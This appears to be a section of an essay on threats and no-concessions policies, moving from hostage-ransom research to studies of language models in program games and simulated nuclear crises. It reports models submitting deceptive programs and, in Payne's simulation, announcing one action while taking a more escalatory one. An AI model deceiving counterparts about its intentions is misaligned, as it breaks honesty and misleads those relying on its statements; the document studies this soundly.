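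RAND's researchers have been more doubtful that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. A study they did in the 1970s found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether more political kidnappings followed. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* reviews 45 years of kidnappings and reports that more recent research also casts doubt on the policy as a deterrent, although one study concludes that American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

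The think tank New America also found no clear link. Its *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, the most from any Western country, compared with 148 from Italy and 143 from France. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. But these totals don't show how many citizens of each country were within kidnappers' reach, or how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if the United States had paid.

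These findings are at least partly compatible. Paying may attract kidnappers even if refusing doesn't deter them, because kidnappers also gain publicity and can throw a government into crisis. Suppose publicity is worth 2 points to the threatener in the running example whenever it carries out a threat. It then gets 1 instead of −1 after a refusal, so it threatens even targets that are certain to refuse. It still gets 4 from targets that pay, so it has more reason to threaten a known payer. A kidnapper who seizes the nearest foreigner is also unresponsive to whether a government pays, because the victim's nationality plays no part in the choice.

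Changes over time are also hard to interpret. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* notes that kidnappings in Latin America declined when governments destroyed the groups responsible, and that embassy takeovers declined as embassies were heavily fortified. Governments were becoming firmer at the same time, which strengthened the belief that firmness caused the declines.

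Hostages have fared much worse when their countries refused to make concessions. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Suppose a country that refuses suffers 100 kidnappings. At the American rate, 75 hostages would not go free. If concessions led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, but four in five hostages went free, 33 to 37 would not.

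This calculation is rough, because it combines data on different groups and periods and leaves out both the suffering of hostages who are eventually freed and the attacks that ransoms might pay for. (New America estimates that ransoms made up at most 4 per cent of Islamic State's income in 2014.) But it shows that a refusal policy can reduce the number of threats and still do more harm than it prevents.

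### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can take part in program games. They asked leading models to predict and classify programs' strategies, and had models submit programs to two-player games and simulated evolution. Some of the submitted programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Models also adapted their programs over repeated games.

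The study tests whether agents can make use of each other's code, as the theory of program games assumes they can. The mixture of strategies fits the folk theorem, under which readable code allows many different outcomes. The deceptive programs would not fool a perfect reader, but a language model reads code only approximately, so another model may be able to mislead it.

Lin and colleagues used language models more systematically. A model reads the opponent's program, writes the best reply it can, and revises that reply using scores from test games and results of software checks. The process repeats as each side responds to the other. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging game on a grid.

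These were cooperative tasks, so nobody had a reason to make threats. An agent that always writes the best reply to its opponent's current code would probably be easy to extort, because the best reply to a program that punishes every refusal is to give in. To resist, the agent would also have to consider how the threatener chose that program.

In both studies, one side can read the other's program but not the language model that wrote it. If a model can replace its program after others have read it, they learn little about what the model will do from reading the program. The results apply most directly to agents that hand control to a short program and can't take it back.

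### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models threaten each other directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

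Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and the use of weapons. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of using tactical nuclear weapons. Measuring the effect of the threats would require comparing these rates with how often models de-escalated after milder moves.

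Even when they de-escalated, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The most accommodating move they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. The rate of compliance was therefore zero by the strict standard of the running example.

A threatener that foresaw its opponent's refusal to yield should have stopped making threats. Instead, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The models behaved like two players in Chicken who both refuse to yield, and neither was deterred by the other's refusal. This is evidence against assuming that refusing to yield is enough to discourage threats. But the models were also competing for territory, so many of their nuclear moves had a purpose even if the opponent never gave in.

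#### How well did the models predict each other?

Payne scored the actions on a scale where nuclear signalling starts at 125 and tactical nuclear use at 450, and full nuclear war scores 1,000. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not these numbers. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' actions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed.

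GPT-5.2 was restrained in these games, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In games without a deadline against the other models, it lost all four it played, while Claude won all six it played. As the theory would suggest, predictability hurt GPT-5.2 because its opponents could predict that it would hold back.

The forecasts failed when games had a deadline. In those games, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight matches against the other models, often by escalating suddenly near the end. In one match, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. Claude had seen GPT-5.2 make a nuclear threat without following through, and expected it to do no more than demonstrate nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

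In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's record was a poor guide to what it would do once the stakes changed, a problem DiGiovanni warned about in his work on bargaining between AI systems.

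Announcements could also mislead. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its top-level ones. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall. This is very different from the situation in theories where each side knows exactly what the other has committed to.

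Models didn't reliably show restraint when playing copies of themselves either. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But each model played itself only once, and these two games used different scenarios, so the difference may not be due to the models.

#### What can role-play show?

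The instructions may explain much of this behaviour. In some scenarios, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again or that it would lose allies if it backed down, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, which Payne acknowledges makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time pressure. He still thinks time pressure is the most likely explanation, because the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios.

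The surrogate-goal experiments showed that instructions also matter in less dramatic settings. A compliance rate therefore applies to a particular model with particular instructions, and a newer model given the same instructions may behave differently.

A model playing a head of state may also be imitating how leaders talk in books about the Cold War. It loses nothing if its country is destroyed, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. His results are better evidence of what such models can do, such as deceive or misjudge an opponent, than of how often they would do it with real weapons or money at stake.

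Payne's models also had to forecast each other from past moves and statements. Researchers could test refusal policies more directly by letting the threatener run a copy of the target before deciding whether to threaten it, and by telling the target about the copy. Some threateners would back off if the copy refused, and others would make the threat anyway. A target that understood the difference would refuse more often when it expected to face a threatener that backs off.
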